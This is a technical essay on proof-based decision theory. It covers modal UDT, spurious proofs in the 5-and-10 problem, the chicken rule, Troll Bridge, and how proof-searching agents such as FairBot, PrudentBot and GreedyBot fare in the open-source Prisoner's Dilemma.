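The first test faces a serious objection. A player's payoff depends on what the opponent does, so a rule about payoffs still depends on the opponent's move. With the payoffs used here, a player who cooperates gets 2 exactly when the opponent cooperates too, so "if I cooperate, I get 2" means the same as "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A critic can say that replacing the second statement with the first only changes the wording of the rule.

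No rule can pass both the first and fifth tests if its choice depends only on what PA, or PA with added consistency axioms, can prove about the agent's own moves and payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can replace each statement about payoffs with a statement about the two players' moves. Mentioning one's own move adds no new behaviour, as Barasz and colleagues showed, so the result is an agent of rank 0. By the proof above, if this agent achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

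Arbital nevertheless says that later work showed PrudentBot to be a special case of proof-based decision theory. That claim is hard to reconcile with the theorem if the rule refers only to the agent's own moves and payoffs. A looser claim, that both belong to the same general approach, would be easier to defend.

The reply to the objection is that a rule needs no special treatment of agents if the opponent is described only in the world model. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. If the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3, so the agent defects. The agent follows the same rule in both cases, and only its description of the situation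 changes. It could also use that rule in Newcomb's problem or to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Moving the opponent into the world model also limits the rule. The agent may consider anything that affects its payoff, but it has no reason to ask what the opponent would do against DefectBot unless the answer helps predict what will happen in the current match.

There is also some evidence that an agent can play against others using a rule that does not treat them specially. Arbital describes a result about players who maximise expected payoff and can each consider the hypothesis that the other is the same sort of player. They use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that use the device themselves, randomising some answers to avoid contradictions. After playing each other and learning from the results, these players come to play Nash equilibria.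 This recovers a central part of game theory without assuming at the start that the other player will play an equilibrium, though it does not give us cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The drawback is that this moves the difficulty to the world model. In the 80% example, the agent needs to know that the opponent's move varies with the output of the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise this if the opponent's program were obfuscated or written in an unfamiliar programming language. They also ask what should happen to other algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it. They know of no formal method suitable for decision theory that answers such questions.

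So the critic is right that the difficulty has moved, but it has moved to the problem of logical counterfactuals, which LDT has to solve anyway, even for Newcomb's problem. That seems a better place for it than a list of test opponents. The theorem about rank 0 agents still applies, so to pass all five tests, a rule must assess "if I defect, I get 3" in a way that does not reduce to a formula about what can be proved about the two players' moves against each other.

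## Can an agent reason only from its own action to its payoff?

Proof-based decision theory is the most direct attempt at a rule that mentions only the agent's own actions and their payoffs. The agent is given its own code and a description of its situation, including any opponent. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, my payoff is u", then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved.

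Soares and Fallenstein write the procedure roughly like this:

```
ProofBasedAgent(situation, own code):
    list the possible payoffs from best to worst
    for each payoff u on the list:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "if I take a, my payoff is u", take a
    if there was no such proof, take the first action
```

Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields a payoff of 3. It finds none, because that payoff requires the players to make different moves and the copies always make the same move. It then looks for a proof of a payoff of 2. "If I cooperate, I get 2" follows from the description of the game, so the agent cooperates.

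Nobody has to tell the agent which part of the situation is its copy, because any proof about the payoff has to account for the agent's output wherever it affects the result. If the copy were written in another programming language, the proof would be longer, but the agent would still find it as long as PA can prove the two programs equivalent.

The search has no time limit, so running it would require a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a practical algorithm.

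### From intuition to proofs

The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* to 13 August 2009, before updateless decision theory had its name. Working out the consequences of each possible output of the agent's program may be too hard, so Dai gave the agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that assigns probabilities to those consequences. He left open how the subroutine would work.

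A year later, Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) used proofs instead. The world is a program that calls the agent and returns a payoff, and the agent can read its own source code and the world's. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, that an action leads to a particular payoff, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Slepnev credits the underlying ideas to Dai, Vladimir Nesov and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

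His example is Newcomb's problem, which in code looks like this:

```
World():
    transparent box = 1,000
    opaque box = 1,000,000 if Agent() is "one box", otherwise 0
    if Agent() is "one box", return opaque box
    otherwise, return opaque box + transparent box
```

The world calls the agent twice, once to make the prediction and once to get the actual choice, and both calls must return the same answer. So "one box" pays 1,000,000 and "both boxes" pays 0 + 1,000 = 1,000. PA can prove both statements from the world's code without examining the agent's code. The agent can't get 1,001,000, because it would have to answer "one box" to the first call and "both boxes" to the second. It therefore takes only the opaque box. Unlike FairBot's rule, the agent's rule applies to this problem without translation.

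Slepnev thought the reason this works was strange, and advised people to read his explanation more than once. The agent is deterministic, so it takes only one action, and its theorems about the other actions all have false premises. But the theorem with the highest payoff has a true premise, because the agent makes it true by choosing the action in that theorem.

### The rule in provability logic

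Slepnev later restated the rule in provability logic, in a version called modal UDT. Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains the translation with a small example. An agent gets 10 for one action and 5 for the other. Let A mean "the agent takes the first action" and U mean "the agent gets 10". In this case, the rule comes down to taking the first action if PA proves that it leads to 10, and otherwise taking the second:

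A ↔ □(A → U)

The situation is U ↔ A. Substituting A for U gives A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves A → A whatever A is, so A is true. The agent therefore takes the first action and gets 10.

With more actions and payoffs, let Aᵢ mean "the agent takes action i" and Uⱼ mean "the agent gets payoff j". The agent searches through the pairs (i, j) in order and takes action i from the first pair for which □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true. If there is no such pair, it takes the default action. Every Aᵢ and Uⱼ in these conditions is inside a box, so by the fixed-point theorem behind modal agents, the agent's choice has exactly one solution.

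The description of the situation doesn't need boxes because, as Fallenstein explains, the world can run the agent to determine its action. The agent can't run a world that contains it, so it must reason about that world abstractly.

### How a false premise proves anything

In PA, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, regardless of q. So if PA proves that an agent will not take some action, it also proves "if the agent takes this action, its payoff is 10", and it proves the same sentence with 0 or a billion in place of 10. Researchers call such proofs spurious.

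The standard example is called the 5-and-10 problem. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill. Suppose the agent does not search from the best payoff down. Instead, it has a list of possible pairs of payoffs, one for each bill. It acts on the first pair that PA can prove, by taking the bill with the higher payoff in that pair. Suppose also that the list happens to begin with this pair, which we can call p:

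"If I take the $5 bill, I get 5, and if I take the $10 bill, I get 0."

1. Suppose PA proves p. The agent then acts on p and takes the $5 bill.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of p is true.
3. It does not take the $10 bill, so the second half has a false premise and is also true.
4. So if PA proves p, then p is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □p → p.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p.

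The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 bill. If the list had begun with "5 for the $5 bill and 10 for the $10 bill", which PA can also prove, the agent would have taken the $10 bill.

The agent never relied on a false statement. The statement that the agent gets 0 if it takes the $10 bill is true in PA's sense of "if", because the agent doesn't take the bill. Checking whether the agent's beliefs are true therefore wouldn't catch the mistake. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post makes the same point about Dai's intuition subroutine. Suppose the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A malicious subroutine could give 99% probability to "action 1 pays 1" and "action 2 pays 5". The agent would then choose action 2, and both statements would be true.

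### Searching from the best payoff down

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids this trap by considering the highest payoffs first. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the agent tests the $5 bill before the $10 bill. The first sentence it tests is "if I take the $5 bill, I get 10". Since the $5 bill never pays 10, this sentence is true only if the agent does not take that bill. But if PA proved the sentence, the agent would immediately take the bill, making the sentence false. Since PA is sound, it cannot prove the sentence. The agent then tests "if I take the $10 bill, I get 10", which PA can prove, and takes the $10 bill.

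The method of levels gives the same result.

| Level | □(the agent does not take the $5 bill) | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | $5 |
| 1 | false | $10 |
| 2 | false | $10 |

The agent takes the $10 bill at every level except level 0, so PA+1 can prove that it does so, but PA cannot. If PA could prove it, PA would also prove that taking the $5 bill pays 10, and the agent would take it instead. The agent avoids this mistake because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

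Soares and Fallenstein give a general version of this argument, which they credit to Benson-Tilsen. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some action. PA then also proves that this action leads to the best payoff on the list, so the search must stop at the best payoff. The agent can't stop by taking that action, since PA has proved that it won't, so it must have found another action that provably leads to the best payoff. If PA is sound, the agent gets that payoff. If PA rules out no action, every proof the agent finds is genuine. In both cases, the agent gets the best payoff that it can prove any action would bring.

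This protects only an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the same search to find the best action for a program that always picks Low, where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that this program never picks Med, so it also proves that picking Med would yield 3. If the search tests Med before High, it recommends Med. The program never acts on the recommendation, so nothing rules out the spurious proof. The ordered search therefore doesn't help work out what would have happened if some other agent had acted differently.

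It also ignores any payoff that PA can't prove. It would choose a certain $1 over a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing, because PA can't prove what the flip will pay. Soares and Fallenstein warn that the same thing may happen without any randomness if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The other repair is more direct. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) presents an agent that uses a proof system S, such as PA, and follows three steps:

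1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action such that S proves that the action leads to it. If there is no such proof for some action, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and people now call it the chicken rule. In a comment, Nesov says he had formulated it that April. If S proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take it, and S would have proved something false. A sound S therefore never proves that the agent will reject a particular action, so the agent never has to use the rule.

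In Newcomb's problem, S proves that taking only the opaque box pays 1,000,000. If S also proved that doing so pays 42, it would follow in S that the agent does not take only the opaque box. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take only that box, so S would be unsound. Therefore, if S is sound, each action has only one provable payoff, the genuine one, and the agent takes only the opaque box.

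The order of the search and the limit on proof length no longer matter. Slepnev disliked the limit in his earlier version because nothing about the situation determined its value. The agent also now chooses well in a clear sense, because if S proves that some action is the best, the agent takes it.

The chicken rule needs an oracle to determine that no proof exists. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012) avoids this by making the check finite. The agent first searches until it has proved a payoff for every action. If the longest proof it used has length L, it then searches all proofs shorter than a much higher limit, such as 10ᴸ, for one showing that it will not take some action. If the agent had relied on a spurious proof, combining it with a short genuine proof about the same action would show that the agent will not take that action. The combined proof would be only a little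 longer than its two parts, so the second search would find it.

The ordered search already contains something like the chicken rule. At level 0 in the table for the 5-and-10 problem, PA "proves" that the agent won't take the $5 bill, so the agent takes it. Modal UDT therefore doesn't need a separate chicken rule.

But the table also shows a weakness that both repairs share. The agent takes the $5 bill only at level 0, which represents the scenario in which PA is inconsistent. So all its conclusions about taking the $5 bill are about a scenario in which its own logic has failed. This is harmless as long as the payoff depends only on which bill it takes.

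### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which it does cause harm. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents the problem as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the basic version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
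|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

PA is consistent, so crossing would be safe. Staying certainly yields 0, so a proof-based agent crosses if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10" and stays otherwise. Let q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10.
3. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
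4. PA therefore proves both that the agent gets −10 and that it gets 10, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves q, then q is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem, it proves q.

The agent concludes that crossing would get it blown up, and it stays. The method of levels shows where this conclusion comes from.

| Level | Is PA inconsistent? | Does the agent cross? | Payoff |
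|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | −10 |
| 1 | no | no | 0 |
| 2 | no | no | 0 |

At level 0, the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. At every other level, it doesn't cross, so q is true because its premise is false. PA therefore proves q, even though the bridge is safe.

Demski doesn't think that staying is a mistake for this agent. It acts only on proofs, and to prove that the bridge is safe, it would need a proof that PA is consistent, which PA can't provide. A comment on *Pitfalls with Proofs*, which retells the story, also links this to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Demski is troubled that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure, and that it reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing.

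In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which gives the problem without the troll, Eisenstat argues that this reasoning runs backwards. The agent's proof search causes it to cross or stay, but the argument starts from the agent crossing, infers that the search must have succeeded, and from that infers that PA is inconsistent. Although an agent can learn what has happened by inferring causes from effects, this is a bad way to work out what an action would bring about.

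*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the same mistake in an agent that uses probabilities. The agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. When it considers the best action, it assumes that it has been damaged and that it would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

### A small risk that the agent cannot weigh

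Demski shows that an agent that uses probabilities can still refuse to cross the bridge, even though it should be able to decide that a small risk is worth taking. If it gave the bridge a 1% chance of blowing up, it would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

His agent gives probability 1 to everything its logic proves and 0 to everything its logic refutes. Its version of the chicken rule is to take any action it gives probability 0, because it can't calculate that action's expected payoff. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are tied. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross.

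Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Staying yields 0, so the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule and not for the expected payoff, and the troll blows up the bridge. Once again, a proof that crossing yields −10 would make that statement true, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent is then certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays.

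The argument barely depends on the payoffs. If the troll's explosion lowered the agent's payoff by only 0.000001, the agent would still refuse to cross for a gain of 10. Refusing is a mistake in this version, because the agent could have weighed the risk and crossed.

It doesn't help to make the agent occasionally cross at random to learn that the bridge is safe. Crossing at random is also a dumb reason to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge on those occasions, and a similar proof still works. Demski says the result also holds for a version of the agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that improves as it runs. This agent may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

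An agent that learns only by trial and error may also fail to learn to cross if the troll punishes its experiments. But if it initially expects crossing to go well, it crosses and keeps crossing. High initial expectations don't help an agent that reasons logically, because the proof overrides them.

### Is the agent wrong to refuse?

One reader, Stuart, objected that the argument depends on the agent staying when it finds no useful proof, and would fail if the agent crossed by default. Demski replied that one can change the troll to also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The changed agent no longer seems to control whether PA is consistent, but it still decides that crossing is bad because crossing would show that something was wrong with it.

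Another commenter thinks the agent's reasoning is sane. If the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so an onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

Demski answers with an analogy to chess. Suppose a player sees that sacrificing her queen forces checkmate in four moves, but she keeps the queen because she reasons that only bad players give up their queens, and a bad player would bungle the next four moves. She should judge the move by what it leads to before she concludes anything about what kind of player would make it. This seems right to me for the agent that uses probabilities. It is less clear for the agent that acts only on proofs, which would have refused to cross anyway.

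Demski also argues that Troll Bridge shows how much proof-based decision theory has in common with evidential decision theory. He compares it to the Smoking Lesion, a standard problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent. Both agents add "I take this action" to what they know and work out what follows, as if they had observed the action. This is awkward for a theory in the LDT family, since an LDT agent is meant to ignore bad news that its choice does not affect, as in the termite example.

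Ranking proofs by length can still give the wrong answer. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that if "p implies q" has a short proof and "p implies not-q" has only much longer ones, then q is what would happen if p were true. Eisenstat devised his example to refute this. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, the proof that crossing would not yield 10 grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and cross. So the shorter proof supports the wrong answer.

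Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which Demski considers much more common than troll bridges. He also mentions the option of accepting that the troll bridge problem may be too hard and that logical agents will remain vulnerable to it. That vulnerability is hard to accept because it comes from how the agent evaluates the actions it doesn't take, which it has to do in every decision.

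A ban on arguments that use Löb's theorem, if broad enough to let the agent cross the bridge, would also rule out the proof that two FairBots cooperate.

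## Does such a rule cooperate when it should?

Modal UDT refers only to the agent's actions and their payoffs, and it works unchanged in Newcomb's problem and in games with any payoffs. But it does not match PrudentBot in the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma. It defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with a copy of itself, but it can't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. Two theorems from Barasz and colleagues show why changing its proof system or search order would not help.

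### From payoffs to moves

Let a mean "the agent cooperates" and b mean "the opponent cooperates". Each payoff comes from exactly one pair of moves, so sentences about payoffs can be rewritten as sentences about moves.

| Sentence about payoffs | Equivalent sentence about moves |
|---|---|
| If I defect, I get 3 | ¬a → b |
| If I cooperate, I get 2 | a → b |
| If I defect, I get 1 | ¬a → ¬b |
| If I cooperate, I get 0 | a → ¬b |

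The other four sentences, such as "if I cooperate, I get 3", pair an action with a payoff it never yields. PA can prove one of these only if it can also prove that the agent does not take that action.

Modal UDT's move in this game therefore follows a formula φ(a, b) in which a and b appear only inside boxes. FairBot's formula uses only b, but by the first theorem, also using one's own move inside a box adds no new behaviour.

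The proof uses two standard facts about provability logic, which *A primer on provability logic* describes as propositional logic plus an operator for "provable".

1. The agent's move satisfies the equation a ↔ φ(a, b).
2. By the fixed-point theorem, there is a formula ψ(b) that does not mention a and satisfies the same equation, so ψ(b) ↔ φ(ψ(b), b).
3. Any two sentences that satisfy this equation are provably equivalent. So PA proves a ↔ ψ(b).

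If the original formula also mentions simpler agents' moves against the opponent, one first replaces those moves with the simpler agents' own formulas. The agent's rank stays the same.

In the method of levels, whether a boxed statement is true at one level depends only on lower levels. Level 0 has none below it, so the formula alone fixes the agent's move there. The agent's move at level 1 depends on both players' moves at level 0, and so on. Given the opponent's moves at the lower levels, the agent's own moves at those levels add no information.

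For example, take an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 2", so that a ↔ □(a → b). If PA proves b, it also proves a → b, and the agent cooperates. Conversely, if the agent cooperates, then PA proves a → b. PA also proves that this proof exists, so it proves a, and therefore b. So the agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, which makes it FairBot.

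The payoff rule plays exactly like a program defined by its opponent's move, even though it looks like decision theory. The critic who called such a rule a mere rewording of a rule about the opponent was therefore right about this case.

### Why FairBot looks like a rock

By the second theorem, if PA proves that an agent X of rank 0 cooperates with FairBot, then X also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof, and PA can check that proof, so FairBot's cooperation is a theorem of PA. An agent of rank 0 cannot distinguish an opponent whose cooperation is a theorem from CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

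A FairBot that searches a stronger theory doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose it searches PA+5 and finds a proof that X cooperates. The search up to that point is a finite computation, so PA can verify its result even if the proof uses axioms that PA can't prove. PA therefore proves that this FairBot cooperates. The same is true of PrudentBot, which cooperates only after finding two proofs. A rank 0 agent that defects against CooperateBot can't achieve mutual cooperation with any of these programs.

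Barasz and colleagues do not apply their theorems to modal UDT, but the second theorem implies that it cannot reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. The theorem covers agents of rank 0 that defect against CooperateBot. Modal UDT has rank 0 when its list of payoffs, order of search, default action and proof system (such as PA or PA+n) are fixed. It defects against CooperateBot because PA proves "if I defect, I get 3", and the ordered search always obtains the best payoff it can prove.

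Every fixed version of modal UDT thus lacks at least one of PrudentBot's four properties, and the missing one is always cooperation with FairBot.

### GreedyBot

A shortened version of modal UDT shows how this failure happens. We can call it GreedyBot because it first looks for a way to get 3.

```
GreedyBot(X):
    if PA proves "if I defect, I get 3", defect
    otherwise, if PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 2", cooperate
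    otherwise, defect
```

GreedyBot's rule is a ↔ ¬□(¬a → b) ∧ □(a → b). GreedyBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that, if GreedyBot cooperates, its opponent does too.

When GreedyBot plays CooperateBot, b is true at every level, so the first search always succeeds and GreedyBot defects and gets 3. Against DefectBot, GreedyBot defects at level 0, cooperates at level 1, and defects from level 2 upwards, so both players defect and get 1.

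When GreedyBot plays a copy of itself, a and b have the same value at every level. The sentence ¬a → b then reduces to a, while a → b is always true, so the formula becomes a ↔ ¬□a. This means a is true exactly when PA does not prove it, like the sentence Gödel used in his incompleteness theorems. The sentence a is false at level 0 and true at every later level. The copies cooperate and get 2 each, but proving that they cooperate requires PA+1.

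PA cannot prove that the copy cooperates, because if it could, the copy would look like CooperateBot and GreedyBot would defect against it.

FairBot needs exactly the proof that is missing here. Its formula is b ↔ □a, which gives the following levels.

| Level | □(¬a → b) | □(a → b) | GreedyBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | defects | cooperates |
| 1 | true | true | defects | defects |
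| 2 | false | true | cooperates | defects |
| 3 | false | false | defects | defects |
| 4 | false | false | defects | defects |

At level 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so FairBot cooperates. GreedyBot exploits this by defecting, so from level 1 upwards PA cannot prove that GreedyBot cooperates, and FairBot defects. Nothing changes after level 3, so both players defect and each get 1.

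GreedyBot gets 1 against FairBot, while PrudentBot gets 2. One could blame FairBot for punishing GreedyBot for the right move in a scenario that never occurs. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, and defecting against it would be correct. But an agent that wants FairBot's cooperation still has to account for FairBot's inability to prove that PA is consistent.

The full search can do even worse. Suppose modal UDT searches for proofs in PA, trying the payoffs in the order 3, 2, 1, 0 and testing defection before cooperation at each payoff. Against FairBot, it defects at levels 0 and 1 and cooperates from level 2 upwards. FairBot cooperates only at level 0. Defecting therefore yields 3 at level 0 and 1 at level 1, so PA can't prove a payoff for defecting. "If I cooperate, I get 0" holds at every level, so PA proves it. Cooperation is the only action whose payoff modal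 UDT can prove, so it cooperates and gets 0, while FairBot gets 3.

If the same search tests cooperation first and defects by default, both players defect. GreedyBot avoids the payoff of 0 because it never searches for a proof that an action yields 0. An agent that compared the two actions sensibly would not treat the certainty of getting the worst payoff on the list as a reason to take an action.

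### MirrorBot

A rule can instead try to check that the opponent's move depends on its own. Call this one MirrorBot.

```
MirrorBot(X):
    search PA for a proof of "if I cooperate, X cooperates"
    search PA+1 for a proof of "if I defect, X defects"
    if both exist, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

The second search is meant to serve the same purpose as PrudentBot's test against DefectBot. It checks what the opponent does if MirrorBot itself defects, which seems more relevant than what the opponent does against DefectBot. MirrorBot's formula is a ↔ □(a → b) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → (¬a → ¬b)).

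MirrorBot is unexploitable for the same reason as GreedyBot. Against FairBot, both boxes are true at level 0, so both players cooperate there. At each later level, both have cooperated at every lower level, so both boxes remain true and both cooperate again. By the same calculation, MirrorBot cooperates with its copy. Against DefectBot, the formula reduces to a ↔ □¬a, which makes a true at level 0 and false at every later level, so MirrorBot defects.

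MirrorBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have got 3 by defecting. Its second search succeeds even though CooperateBot cooperates whatever MirrorBot does. Since b is true, "if I defect, X defects" is equivalent in PA to "I don't defect". The formula becomes a ↔ □(¬□⊥ → a), meaning that MirrorBot cooperates exactly when PA+1 proves that it cooperates. Any PA proof of a is also a PA+1 proof of it, so PA proves □a → a. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a, so MirrorBot cooperates.

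MirrorBot has proved that it won't defect, so every sentence beginning "if I defect" is true, including "if I defect, CooperateBot defects". The spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem use a false premise in the same way. The test fails to detect CooperateBot because it depends on what follows from an action that the agent has already ruled out.

The table gives each program's payoff against each opponent.

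| Opponent | GreedyBot | MirrorBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Its own copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A small change can move a rule from one column to the other. Suppose an agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that both players make the same move, so that a ↔ □(a ↔ b). It cooperates with FairBot and its copy, but also with CooperateBot, as MirrorBot does. If we add the condition that it must defect when PA proves a contradiction, its move at level 0 changes from cooperation to defection. It then defects against CooperateBot and still cooperates with its copy, but it and FairBot defect against each other, as GreedyBot and FairBot do. Although the condition concerns only an inconsistent PA, it changes the outcomes against CooperateBot and FairBot together, as the theorem requires.

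### Using a weak and a strong proof system

*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes another agent that considers only the match it is playing. Part of the motivation is that PrudentBot considers a world in which someone has replaced its code with DefectBot's. A real opponent might notice this odd change and decide that investigating it mattered more than the game. A commenter replies that no such replacement happens in the formal model, where this check concerns only what the opponent does in another match.

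The agent uses a weak proof system W and a strong one S. It defects if W proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if S proves this but W does not, and defects if neither does. A commenter suggests calling it Explobot. The idea is that a rock's cooperation should be easy to prove, while that of an agent that reasons about its opponent should be harder. FairBot is the special case in which W is too weak to prove anything.

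When W is PA and S is PA+1, Explobot defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with its copy. But Explobot and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other, as noted in another comment. FairBot can't prove in PA that the search in W will fail, so it can't prove that Explobot will cooperate. A further comment shows that a FairBot could cooperate with Explobot only if the FairBot's own theory proved W consistent.

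Even a FairBot with such a theory would not achieve mutual cooperation with Explobot. If FairBot found a proof and cooperated, PA could verify that finite search, so W would prove that FairBot cooperates, and Explobot would defect. Explobot therefore can't cooperate with any FairBot while W is as strong as PA, although the post presents it as cooperating with some.

Its variant with limits on proof length is more promising. W and S use the same axioms, but S allows much longer proofs, long enough to check every short proof and show that none succeeds. The second theorem relies on PA being able to check FairBot's proof, and that check adds to the proof's length. CooperateBot's cooperation might have a proof within the short limit when FairBot's does not.

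The result would then depend on how hard the opponent's code is to analyse. There might be no short proof that a CooperateBot written in convoluted code cooperates, so Explobot could misclassify it as a FairBot. The programmer would also have to choose both length limits, much as Oesterheld had to choose a probability threshold for PrudentBot. The limits offer a way around the theorem, but they use proof length as a proxy for whether the opponent's move depends on the agent's.

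### Is PrudentBot a special case?

Arbital's introductions for computer scientists and analytic philosophers both describe PrudentBot as a special case of proof-based decision theory, without giving a source. If that theory is modal UDT, the claim is false, because no sound version of modal UDT reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot.

The closest supporting result is in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, which compares modal UDT with any other decision theory T that can be written in provability logic. On a certain class of problems, modal UDT does at least as well as T if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action T takes and what outcome T gets.

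The problems must be provably extensional, meaning that PA proves that the outcome depends only on the agent's action, not on how the agent chose it. Suppose T takes action i and gets payoff u, and modal UDT's proof system can prove this. Since every agent that takes action i gets the same payoff, the system can also prove "if I take action i, I get u". Modal UDT searches from the best payoff down, so it will find that proof unless it first finds a proof for a better payoff.

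Playing CooperateBot or DefectBot is extensional, since neither opponent's action depends on the agent. In those matches, modal UDT gets the same payoffs as PrudentBot. Playing FairBot is not extensional, because two programs can take the same action against it and get different payoffs. CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot and gets 2. A program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent also cooperates, but PA can't prove that it does, so FairBot defects and the program gets 0.

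The result also lets the proof system vary with the problem and the rival theory. No single version of modal UDT does best on every extensional problem. For any fixed version, there is a problem that computes what that version would do, punishes every agent that makes the same choice, and rewards every agent that makes the other one. The fixed version loses on this problem, although a program that simply takes the other action wins.

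In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no choice of proof system lets a sound version of the rule achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. Every sound version defects against CooperateBot, and by the second theorem this rules out mutual cooperation with FairBot.

The claim could still hold in a looser sense. A broader proof-based theory could include PrudentBot if it let an agent consider matches against third programs, but it would then no longer be restricted to the agent's own choices and payoffs. It might also include PrudentBot if it used a better conditional than PA's "if". The introduction for philosophers acknowledges that the proof formalism has "weird edge cases" and only sometimes captures the intended idea of logical conditioning.

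### Even strong theories cannot always predict the agent

GreedyBot and FairBot fail to cooperate because PA can't predict GreedyBot. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives examples where even a theory much stronger than PA can't predict a well-designed proof-based agent, so others can't use that theory to respond to the agent's choice.

The post considers a version called escalating modal UDT. Each time a proof search fails, the agent moves to a stronger theory, from PA to PA+1, then PA+2, and so on. Its later searches can then use the consistency of the earlier theories to prove that the earlier searches failed. An earlier conjecture held that, in simple environments, a theory with more consistency axioms than the agent has proof searches could always predict the agent's action. It also held that no program that always takes the same action could do better than the agent if the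 environment depended only on the agent's action and on such predictions.

Both parts are false. In the counterexamples, the two actions are α and β. In the first, α yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β. The agent takes β, but PA+100 cannot prove it.

The method of levels shows why. PA+100 proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds at every level from 100 up. At level 100, no lower level can count against a PA+100 proof, so PA+100 "proves" everything there, including that the agent takes β. Because the same is true at every level below 100, the agent's first search, which is in PA, finds a "proof" at level 100 that α yields 10, and the agent takes α. Since the agent doesn't take β at level 100, PA+100 has no proof that it does.

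The second counterexample shows what this can cost the agent.

| Action | PA+100 proves that the agent takes β | PA+100 does not prove it |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 10 |
| β | 5 | 5 |

The agent first searches for a PA proof that α yields 10. Such a proof would have to rule out a PA+100 proof that the agent takes β, which PA can't do because it can't prove PA+100 consistent. The next two searches, for proofs that β yields 10 and that α yields 5, also fail. The fourth search finds a proof that β yields 5, so the agent takes β and gets 5. A program that always takes α gets 10, because PA+100 proves that it takes α and, being consistent, does not prove that it takes β.

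The agent needs fewer than 100 searches, but 100 consistency axioms do not make it predictable. The post suggests a predictor that uses PA plus every true statement of roughly the form "no number has this checkable property". The consistency of PA+n has this form for every n, since it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. But no algorithm can list all the true statements of this form, so nobody could program such a predictor.

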